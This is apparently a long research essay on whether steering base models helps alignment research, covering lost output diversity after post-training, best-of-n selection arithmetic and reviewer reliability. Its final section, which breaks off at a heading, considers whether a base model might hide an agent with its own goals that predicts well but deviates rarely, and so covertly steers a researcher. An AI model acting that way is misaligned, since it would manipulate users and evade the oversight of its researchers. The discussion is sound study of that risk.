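Another commenter defended babble without claiming that it would contain solutions. People tend to keep thinking in the same direction, and changing direction takes effort. A language model's text is random enough to suggest something new and relevant enough to keep the researcher on topic, so it widens the range of directions open to them. The researcher still chooses the direction and does all the work. Because the text only has to prompt a useful thought, it doesn't matter that random text is unlikely to contain a solution.

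*Cyborgism* similarly suggests using a model to break unproductive habits of thought. Dupuis and janus add that a colleague's remark can help even if it is wrong, because the surprise alone sometimes supplies a missing connection.

The commenter had not tried using Loom this way but thought it seemed well suited to the task, and expected it to make brainstorming easier without greatly increasing productivity. A colleague can offer the same kind of help, and so can a rubber duck, the toy to which some programmers explain their problems. The model is more stimulating than the duck and does not take up a colleague's time. However, a researcher who took the babble seriously might drift towards ideas that sounded right and lose the habit of working out how things function.

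This defence survives Wentworth's objection, but it supports a much weaker strategy than the one Dupuis and janus proposed. An occasional nudge is useful, but it would not produce the large speedup described in premise 6 unless researchers spend much of their time stuck for lack of one.

### What slows researchers down

Wentworth's other imaginary tool-builders illustrate which parts of his research he thinks take the most time. One offers him a better programming environment. He would try it, but coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. Another offers a program that proves theorems. Most of his effort goes into finding the right mathematical definition of an intuitive idea. The program could show that a definition did not support the theorem he wanted, but not how close he was to the right one.

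He advised anyone who wanted to build tools to do alignment research first, because someone without that experience would probably solve the wrong problem. A commenter working on such tools mostly agreed and had already spent six months doing research for this reason. Another thought the advice was too strong, since general tools such as literature search had helped many fields whose problems the builders did not know in detail.

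Researchers had described their difficulties a year earlier, in a survey that janus helped to run. Thibodeau, Kirchner, janus and colleagues (2022), in *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, reported 22 responses from people who spent most of their time reading, discussing, writing and brainstorming. The answers they quote on bottlenecks are varied:

- Coding new ideas is slow, especially in interpretability.
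- One person had produced "far too many ideas" to organise, and could not find the relevant ones when needed.
- Turning an intuitive idea into a suitable mathematical model is hard, and so is proving anything about it.
- It is hard to think of concrete experiments that really advance a theory.
- One person's biggest difficulty was not knowing whether an idea was good or worth sharing.
- There is too much research and discussion to keep up with.

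Nobody quoted there complains of having too few ideas in general. Two of the difficulties involve finding a new mathematical model or experiment, but it has to meet strict conditions, which is Wentworth's point. The sample is small, and Thibodeau and colleagues chose the quotations. Self-reports are also a poor way to detect a shortage of unusual ideas, because researchers who have never thought of a better approach won't notice that it is missing.

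When asked about possible tools, the same people were less keen on one of janus's own uses of base models, an imitation Alignment Forum with posts and comments written by GPT. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that gave feedback on their writing. Several also said discussion with colleagues was highly valuable, though it took up little of their time, under 2% in one case. They mainly wanted help judging and improving the ideas they already had.

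Some empirical researchers don't think a shortage of ideas is the main obstacle in alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field needs ways to turn large amounts of computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. Varied ideas would still help, but the experiments would limit the pace of the work.

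The strongest recent support for premise 2 comes from interviews that MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Most of their organisations wanted people who could quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experimental work and good ideas would become relatively scarce.

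This is a forecast, and MATS Research presents its findings as impressions from interviews. It found current shortages of senior people who could supervise others and of "research taste", the ability to recognise promising directions and scope a project without constant guidance. People who use a base model to generate new directions need research taste each time they choose which branch to follow.

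## Generative breadth in base models and chat models

Premise 3 is that a base model offers a wide range of ideas and that post-training narrows it. This range matters because a researcher's good taste is of little use if the model keeps offering the same idea. *Cyborgism* attributes the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and claims that after either one, everything a user gets passes through the "preferences and biases" of something like an agent. Since 2023, several groups have measured how post-training affects variety. They have good evidence that it narrows a model's output, but much weaker evidence that the lost output would have been useful.

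### Randomness, wording and ideas

Suppose a researcher asks a model five times what could go wrong with an oracle that gets a fixed amount of computing power for each question. The output is random if she can't predict the answers, but even unpredictable answers in different words may all make the same point about computing power. She gets generative breadth only if they raise different problems that bear on her question. An unexpected digression on the price of computer chips wouldn't count, because it doesn't help her.

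Researchers measure variety of wording by counting distinct sequences of words. For variety of meaning, they usually use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from each text so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 when the texts mean much the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers can also sort outputs into ideas and compute an effective number of ideas:

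N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of outputs that express idea i. Four equally common ideas give N = 4, and N falls towards 1 as one idea's share approaches 1.

### How training narrows a model's output

The reward in RLHF usually comes with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, each response y ends up with the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

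where p₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model starts with four equally likely ideas:

| Idea | Reward | Before training | Strong penalty (β = 1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 25% | 35.8% | 87.6% |
| B | 0.8 | 25% | 29.3% | 11.8% |
| C | 0.5 | 25% | 21.7% | 0.6% |
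| D | 0 | 25% | 13.2% | 0.004% |
| Effective number of ideas | | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

Raters liked B almost as much as A, but the model trained with a weak penalty gives A seven times as often as B. Applying a temperature of 10 to whole ideas would turn the last column back into the one before it, but temperature acts on single tokens, so a setting high enough to bring back idea D also garbles the sentences.

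*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes chat models' narrower output to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. In the formula, if raters add a familiarity bonus of α ln p₀(y), training raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If that power is 5, two equally good ideas that start at 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows output more simply: if the example responses come from a narrow range, the model's own responses will too.

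### The same model before and after

The best-known early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. It also described a trade-off between diversity and generalisation, or how well a model handles new inputs.

The most detailed comparison so far uses Olmo 3, whose makers released versions from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value. To measure diversity, they generated 16 outputs per prompt and calculated the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. It was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think (trained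 to reason before answering) and 0.11 for Instruct (the ordinary chat version).

Variety of wording did not fall in the same way. For short stories, the Think model's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judging by vocabulary alone would suggest that post-training made the stories more varied.

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from the written reasoning of only two other models. Instruct used broader data and lost 38% at that stage, then another 23% in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A third set of versions skipped both stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, keeping 93% of its variety. Training on a reward therefore doesn't always narrow a model much, though these rewards mostly came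 from checkable tasks rather than from people's preferences. These versions were also much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of the problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 93% for Think.

Reliability matters because some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again using only the correct outputs. Correct outputs accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one coding test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. In the story task, a model acting as judge preferred both the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Alignment ideas have no answer key, so nobody can yet say whether a base model's breadth on an alignment question is more like its breadth on the coding test or on the instruction test. Karouzos and colleagues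 ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's makers recommend 1.0, so they may have understated its range.

The gap in variety between base models and chat models appears to grow with model size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their official post-trained versions in two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, with one word each. The stories became more varied with size among the base models but less varied among the post-trained ones.

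This supports premise 3, because it suggests that the reason to prefer a base model gets stronger with scale. However, a story set in Lagos is as good as one set in Lisbon, whereas objections to an alignment proposal usually differ in value. Springer and colleagues also note that many of the base models' outputs are low quality or off topic. To preserve variety in chat models, they attach short descriptions of topic and content to documents during pre-training, then prevent post-training from changing how the model predicts those descriptions. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety on the story test while still learning to follow instructions. If this works at larger scales, researchers could get much of a base model's breadth from a chat model, which would weaken the case for steering base models.

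### Random numbers and original poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions at two sizes. They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, which fits the arithmetic of familiarity above.

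They then had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that was given the probabilities of their next moves. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate. For its post-trained versions, the gap ranged from 21 to 50 points.

These tests show that base models are less predictable, but random output would score even higher, so the tests don't show that base models have more ideas. The third test, a poetry contest, is closer to what a researcher needs. West and Potts had three large models each write five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people judged pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one, and its poems were the readers' favourite on one topic. Across all the poems, the rank correlation with preference was −0.08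 for originality and 0.34 for pleasantness.

RLHF trains models on preferences like these, so it would tend to make them less original. Dupuis and janus made much the same guess from experience. The contest had only 60 poems, and people's judgment that a poem is original is weak evidence about whether an original idea in alignment research would survive scrutiny.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The most widely discussed result on this subject is only indirect evidence for premise 3. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto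 for a page about wealth and self-help.

Springer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that post-training narrows output, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions. Jiang and colleagues suggest training data, alignment and memorisation as possible causes but don't settle on one. If the cause is that most developers train on similar web text, base models will have the same problem.

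Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look alike even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs of responses with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, which used a sampling method meant to increase diversity, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8. The models therefore repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest.

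Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Other comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, were much rarer. Among responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. That is narrow, but Heraclitus also compared time to a river, and nobody knows how often people would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online pilot, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

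### Asking a chat model for variety

A researcher with a chat model can ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of phrasing the request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. With the poet prompt, the number of independent directions in which responses differed, a measure based on embeddings, rose from 44 to 120. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, but the share it could not classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

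In *Verbalized Sampling*, the user instead asks the model to list several responses with their probabilities, then picks from the list, so the wide range appears inside one answer. Later tests have been mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking the model for all the answers it could think of. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the method reduced a small model's sampling error by at most 12%, though the original paper reports larger gains with larger models.

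Both versions rely on a model having the earlier items in its context as it writes a list. West and Potts found the same effect with numbers. When they asked for ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained models spread their choices far more evenly than when they gave one number at a time, and three of the four larger ones did better than the base model on this measure. They did so by avoiding repeats, which a random sequence would contain. West and Potts rightly count this as a failure of randomness, but someone who wants ten objections to a proposal would rather have ten different ones than a random sample with three repeats.

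So a chat model can often produce more variety than it shows by default, but prompting does not seem to recover all of it. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models and found them much less varied than human writers, though asking a model for another answer in the same conversation helped. Springer and colleagues found that having a model brainstorm first, or write several stories in one go, narrowed the gap with the base models but did not close it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot fix the problem, but they base this on an experiment that only removed the reasoning step from the Think models and did not test prompts that ask for variety.

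This weakens premise 3 as a practical argument. A researcher who needs twenty starting points can ask a chat model for a list, discard the familiar ones and ask again. A base model has a clearer advantage when she wants to branch in the middle of an argument, as Loom lets her do. She then needs several independent continuations of the same half-finished sentence, and a chat model tends to favor one.

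### Can chat models simply have better ideas?

A narrow range of ideas may not matter if the ideas are good. Karouzos and colleagues summarise *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) as finding that models trained on human preferences produced more variety than other models when only high-quality outputs were counted.

The best-known tests of research ideas also used chat models. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported an experiment with more than 100 natural language processing researchers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Some of the researchers wrote project proposals on set topics, while a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, generated and ranked many ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know which proposals came from people rated the system's as more novel and slightly less feasible.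 Si and colleagues also found that the system repeated itself when it generated ideas in bulk.

Both findings can be true. An idea counts as novel here if it is unfamiliar to the reviewer, and a model can keep repeating a small set of ideas that reviewers have not seen. A researcher who reads a few proposals may be impressed, and would notice the repetition only after reading hundreds.

In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources and write short papers on the results. Reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores fell more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones, and the machine's advantage in novelty disappeared. Much of the original advantage had therefore come from how the proposals read, which became clear only after researchers had spent many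 hours carrying out each idea.

For alignment research, this is a reason to be cautious about any source of ideas, including base models. A bad idea about training methods fails visibly when someone runs the experiment, but a flawed definition of a safe oracle can sound promising for years. The same evidence is also relevant to Wentworth's view that random ideas rarely satisfy the known constraints, because the proposals in the first study misled even expert reviewers.

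None of the experiments described here compared base models with chat models on generating research ideas, in alignment or any other field. The direct comparisons used stories, poems, numbers, summaries and test questions, and the studies of research ideas left out base models. A direct test would not be very hard to design. Each kind of model would draft ideas on the same open problems, a person would select from both sets, and alignment researchers would rate the selected ideas without knowing which kind of model produced them. The follow-up would be harder, since judging an idea in conceptual research may take longer than the 2025 study allowed.

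### One researcher and a whole field

A tool can help individual researchers while making their field less varied. In a 2024 *Science Advances* paper, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some alone and others with the option of asking GPT-4 for one or several story ideas. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more like one another than the ones people wrote alone. Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar result from the same year, that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas.

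Some arithmetic shows how large the effect could be in a small field. Suppose there are 20 possible approaches to a problem, and 20 researchers each take one suggestion from a model. If the model gives every approach equal probability, the group will cover on average

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

of them. If the model instead gives one approach 80% of the time, about the share that rivers had among the metaphors, and divides the rest equally, the group covers about 4.6. Each researcher may still be better off than before, if the popular approach is better than what they would have thought of alone. Nobody has to make a mistake for the field to end up exploring a third as much.

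This matters more for alignment research than for story writing. The researchers in the 2024 survey thought the field's agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well. A tool that brings everyone to the same approach would make that coverage worse even if every user found it helpful, so surveys of user satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

Base models ought to do better here because their output is less concentrated. But the advantage is smaller than it looks if different base models were trained on much the same web pages, or if researchers who studied in the same places keep the same branches. People who steer a base model write their own opening text, which helps because two people rarely start from the same distribution. The fine-tuned personal models that Dupuis and janus imagined would make people's results differ more, since each model would have learned from a different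 person's writing.

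## Selection: when a wide range of outputs helps a researcher

Much of the extra variety in a base model's output is poor, so it helps only a researcher who can find the good parts. *Cyborgism* argues that variance is valuable to someone who keeps only the best output. This holds for a researcher who always recognises the best output, and Premise 4 is that real researchers come close enough to this for the argument to apply to them.

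### The best of n outputs

Suppose every output has a true quality, and the qualities of a model's outputs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. If a perfect judge picks the best of n outputs, its average quality is

m + s·E(n)

E(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

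Real judges make mistakes. Let r be the correlation between a judge's ratings and true quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who might as well choose at random. The output she rates highest stands, on average, E(n) standard deviations above her mean rating, but only a fraction r of that lead is real. The average quality of her choice is therefore

m + r·s·E(n)

Take a chat model with m = 0 and s = 1, and a base model that is worse on average but more varied, with m = −1 and s = 2:

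| Outputs | Judge | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | r = 1 | 1.54 | 2.08 |
| 10 | r = 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | r = 0.3 | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| 100 | r = 1 | 2.51 | 4.02 |
| 100 | r = 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In this example, the base model is the better choice when r·E(n) is greater than 1. For that, the judge needs an r of about 0.65 with 10 outputs and about 0.40 with 100. With three outputs or fewer, even a perfect judge should use the chat model. The values of m and s are invented, and nobody has measured them for alignment ideas. If the base model's mean were only 0.5 lower than the chat model's, the required r would halve.

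Because janus keeps generating until an output is good enough, the choice of model also depends on how good the output must be. A perfect judge needs about 6 outputs from either model to get one of quality 1. For quality 2 she needs about 15 from the base model and 44 from the chat model, and for quality 3 about 44 and 741. The case for base models is therefore strongest when a researcher wants an exceptional output and can recognize it.

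### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The table gives the judge the same r for both models, which may be unfair to base models, because it is easier to rank things that differ a lot. Suppose instead that the typical size of her errors, e, stays the same whichever model she uses. Then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

and a judge with r = 0.3 on the chat model would have r = 0.53 on the base model. With ten outputs, the base model would now win by 0.64 to 0.46, where the table has it losing. It would keep its lead until her r on the chat model fell to about 0.24.

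However, the easiest difference to see in a base model's output is between rubbish and everything else. A researcher who always spots the worst five of ten outputs but picks at random from the other five would average 0.48 with the base model and 0.74 with the chat model. In a large batch, her decisions to keep or discard would correlate at about 0.80 with quality, well above the break-even point of 0.65, yet she would still do better with the chat model. The formula is right only if her ratings separate the excellent from the good as reliably as the good from the bad.

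Quality may also have a longer upper tail than a bell curve. For an exponential distribution, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average best of n is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) − 1

which is 1.93 for 10 outputs and 4.19 for 100, compared with 1.54 and 2.51 for the bell curve. A long tail makes generating many outputs more worthwhile. Research papers seem to have one, at least in citations. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up the papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. But errors of judgment can have long tails too. If a judge occasionally overrates something wildly, then in a large enough batch her favourite will tend to be the output she most overrated.

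The formula also treats the n outputs as independent. This is less often true of chat models, since they repeat themselves. If ten outputs from the chat model contained only four distinct ideas of the same average quality, the r needed to prefer the base model would fall from 0.65 to about 0.49.

### How well experts agree

No study has measured r for alignment researchers reading base model output. The nearest evidence comes from reviewers of machine learning papers. Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014 and sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. The correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.55. After adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in individual scores to opinions that other reviewers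 did not share.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if papers had been accepted at random. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had run again. The committees agreed much less on the best papers. They chose 29 and 25 for talks or special mention, and only 3 were on both lists. Some of this disagreement matters little, since committee chairs often described the disputed papers as borderline, and a wrong choice between papers of similar quality does almost no harm. Still, a person steering a language model is trying to find the best of a batch, and these committees did that barely better than chance.

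Agreement between judges limits how accurate they can be. If two equally good judges share only their perception of true quality, their ratings correlate at r², where r is each judge's correlation with true quality. A shared prejudice raises the correlation between their ratings without raising r, so r cannot exceed the square root of that correlation. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes a related point about grant reviewers, whose modest agreement limits how closely any outside measure can match their scores. It attributes the disagreement more to the many sides of a proposal that reviewers have to weigh than to incompetence.

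Three recent sources allow a rough estimate of this ceiling for a single reviewer. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated that paper quality explains 38% to 58% of the variation in scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and finds that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If ratings follow a bell curve, agreement on a share p of pairs implies a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)), here about 0.34. *PRAIB* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. This estimate treats alpha as an approximate correlation.

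| Source | Agreement between single reviewers | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, ICLR | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 46 conferences | about 0.34 | 0.58 |
| *PRAIB*, ICLR | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| *PRAIB*, NeurIPS | 0.18 to 0.26 | 0.42 to 0.51 |

Only Huang's higher estimates exceed the 0.65 needed with ten outputs, and Huang warns that these are probably too high, because reviewers discuss papers before settling their scores and the resulting agreement is treated as quality in the model. A whole committee has a higher ceiling, about 0.74 to 0.77 on the NeurIPS figures. With 100 outputs, a single reviewer at any of these ceilings would do better with the base model.

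### How well experts predict results

These are upper limits, and the true r may be far lower. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree and still be wrong. They compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among rejected ones. Reviewers were therefore better at identifying weak papers than strong ones, much like the imaginary researcher who can only discard the worse half. However, citations are a flawed measure of quality, and some of the gap is expected because the accepted papers had already been selected on much the same scores.

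A more direct test asks experts to predict which of two ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took 45 pairs of ideas from published papers on natural language processing, with experimental results showing which idea performed better. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, most of whom had published on their topic. The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, slightly worse than chance. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact raised this to 60.0%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.31, a level at which the base model in the worked example does worse.

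The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% or so expected from five people tossing coins. Wen and colleagues compare the experts' agreement to that among conference reviewers. The test was small and deliberately hard. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so neither was likely to be bad, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. A researcher choosing among a base model's continuations faces wider differences in quality but gives each one much less time.

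### Fluent text

So far we have treated the judge's errors as random, but a judge can also consistently favour the wrong things, probably including good writing. Wen and colleagues found that human experts often preferred the more mathematically complex idea when it was less effective.

The execution study by Si and colleagues shows how large such an error can be. Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers gave the language model's ideas an average of 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, and the human researchers' ideas 4.83. Afterwards the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78. The model's scores fell by a statistically significantly larger amount, but the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant across the 43 projects. For most measures, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated. For the model's ideas, the correlation on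 excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards.

If r is negative, generating more outputs lowers the average quality of the chosen one. With r = −0.3 and ten outputs, that average is −0.46 for the chat model and −1.92 for the base model. Excitement is also close to what a person steering a model responds to. *Cyborgism* recommends high variance because it produces outputs that "we would judge as quite creative and interesting". But the ideas in this study came from a chat model, and the result rests on only 24 of them.

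Base models might be more or less prone to this problem than chat models. Their rambling output is less polished, so a reader may be less inclined to trust it. But it also varies more in style. A chat model writes everything in much the same smooth style, so a reader is left comparing the content, while some of a base model's continuations read like a published essay and others like spam. A reader who unconsciously rewards good prose will then choose partly on style. An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of content by having someone rewrite all the continuations in the same plain style before researchers rate them.

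### Weak standards and good taste

Premises 2 and 4 are in tension. A field without a settled approach may need a wide range of ideas, but it also lacks agreed standards for judging them, and its researchers seldom find out whether they judged correctly. The reviewers and experts described above work in a field with benchmarks and quick experiments, and their r still seems modest. There is little reason to expect a higher r for judgments about definitions of a safe oracle.

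Research judgment has been measured best on problems with fast, clear feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and AI models eight open-ended machine learning tasks chosen for that kind of feedback. The person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. Fast, clear feedback makes judgment measurable, but it also weakens the case for having a human do the selecting. In conceptual work, humans have less competition as judges, but nobody knows how good their judgment is.

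One reply is that a researcher may sense that a direction is promising long before she can give reasons that would persuade a rival school, so a few people may judge very well even when agreement across the field is low. Suppose a field has four schools of equal size, and r is 0.8 in one and zero in the others. If each researcher chose from ten outputs, members of the first school would average 1.46 with the base model and 1.23 with the chat model. Everyone else would average −1 with the base model and 0 with the chat model. If the field later recognised the best result, as electricians recognised Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, it might gain overall even though most of its members had wasted their time.

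Some evidence suggests that judges differ this much. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a forecasting contest about business ventures, the best human expert's rankings had a correlation of 0.45 with the outcomes, while another expert did about as well as chance. Among the NeurIPS reviewers, the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was how confident reviewers were in their reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. That could mean reviewers sensed something their scores left out, although Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence mostly reflected clear writing. Even if good judges exist, a field cannot easily identify them without outcomes to check against, and each school will believe that its own taste is the right one.

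The other reply, which the commenter who argued with Wentworth also made, is that bad ideas are cheap to discard in discussion. Discussion can also raise r. If k judges make independent errors, the r of their average rating is

r·√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

so eight colleagues with an r of 0.3 each would together reach 0.66, just enough to favour the base model at ten outputs. This works only if each colleague has some real ability to judge and they don't share the same biases. The majority votes in Wen and colleagues' study show what happens otherwise.

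Quickly discarding weak outputs helps most when the researcher can test the rest. The researcher who can only spot the worse half of ten outputs would get the best of all ten, an average of 2.08 with the base model, if she could run an experiment on each of the five she kept. Researchers in interpretability or evaluation can often do this, but a researcher comparing five definitions of a safe oracle usually can't and has to rely on more discussion.

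Another option is to have a model judge the ideas. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past ideas with known outcomes, and it picked the better idea in 64.4% of the pairs on which the experts had failed. Models without this training did no better than chance. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) likewise notes that the best predictions about research ideas come from models fine-tuned on past results. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable record of which ideas worked. Researchers could start one by recording their ratings of new ideas and revisiting them a year or two later.

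## Simulators, agents and who steers

A researcher can only choose among the continuations a base model produces, however well she judges them. If the model had aims of its own, they could shape her choice without her noticing. Premise 5 is that it has none, so the person is the only one steering. There is a good argument that base models lack aims, but it doesn't show that only the person steers, because a text can drift in a particular direction even if the model isn't aiming for it.

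### What prediction training rewards

During pre-training, the model predicts text that already exists. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The committee tested the oracle and found it unsafe." After "found it", the model may give "unsafe" a probability of 90% or 1%, but the document continues the same way. The training procedure computes the penalty and moves on to the next word. In *Cyborgism*, Dupuis and janus say that, from the model's perspective, the text has already happened.

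The penalty also discourages a model from favouring one outcome. Suppose that half of all documents with this opening continue with "safe" and half with "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of p, its average penalty is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This penalty is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.693. It rises to 0.714 at p = 0.6 and 1.204 at p = 0.9, so training would push a strongly biased model back towards even odds. At p = 0.51 it is only 0.0002 above the minimum, so small biases can survive training. But nothing in the procedure makes them all point the same way across millions of documents, as an agent's nudges would.

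Marks and colleagues cite 2017 work in which neural networks that started from random numbers became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning, without studying human games. Each move changed the rest of the game, and the reward depended on who won, so the networks learned to choose moves for their effects. By contrast, a base model's predictions during pre-training don't affect the text that follows, because the procedure never samples from them or adds anything to the text.

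An agent that valued accurate prediction would have a reason to make its own text easier to predict, for instance by repeating itself. janus made this point in 2022 and reported no sign of such an agent. Base models do get stuck in loops, but Dupuis and janus explain this more simply. Every token in the prompt is evidence about what comes next, so a phrase that has already appeared three times will probably appear again.

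A network could in principle contain something that training did not reward. Training would barely penalize an agent with other goals if it predicted accurately nearly all the time and deviated only in rare situations. Marks and colleagues mention the view that even a base model is an agent using a predictor for its own ends, but they consider it extreme and don't discuss it further. The best reason to doubt this view is that such an agent would need extra machinery, and training would tend to use that capacity for better predictions instead.

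### Computing ahead is not steering

Dupuis and janus add the qualification in a footnote that training also adjusts a model's internal results at one position in a text to help predict later tokens, because those results feed into later predictions. The model may even predict the next token slightly less well to predict later ones better. When a detective story introduces a gardener, for example, the next word may be easy to guess, but the model could already be working out whether the gardener is guilty, because the answer will improve its predictions several pages later.

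A base model looks further than one token ahead, but in training it can only work out where a text is going, not send it there. The distinction is harder to see when someone uses the model to generate new text. Poets often choose a word because of a rhyme two lines later, so a model that predicts poems well will also produce words that prepare for a rhyme. This is the kind of planning a poet does, though, and the next prompt may call for a writer who plans nothing.

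Dupuis and janus suggest that a tool like Loom could show the user how much the model is drawing on distant parts of the text and how much on the most recent tokens. This would not show her where the text is heading.

### Characters with goals

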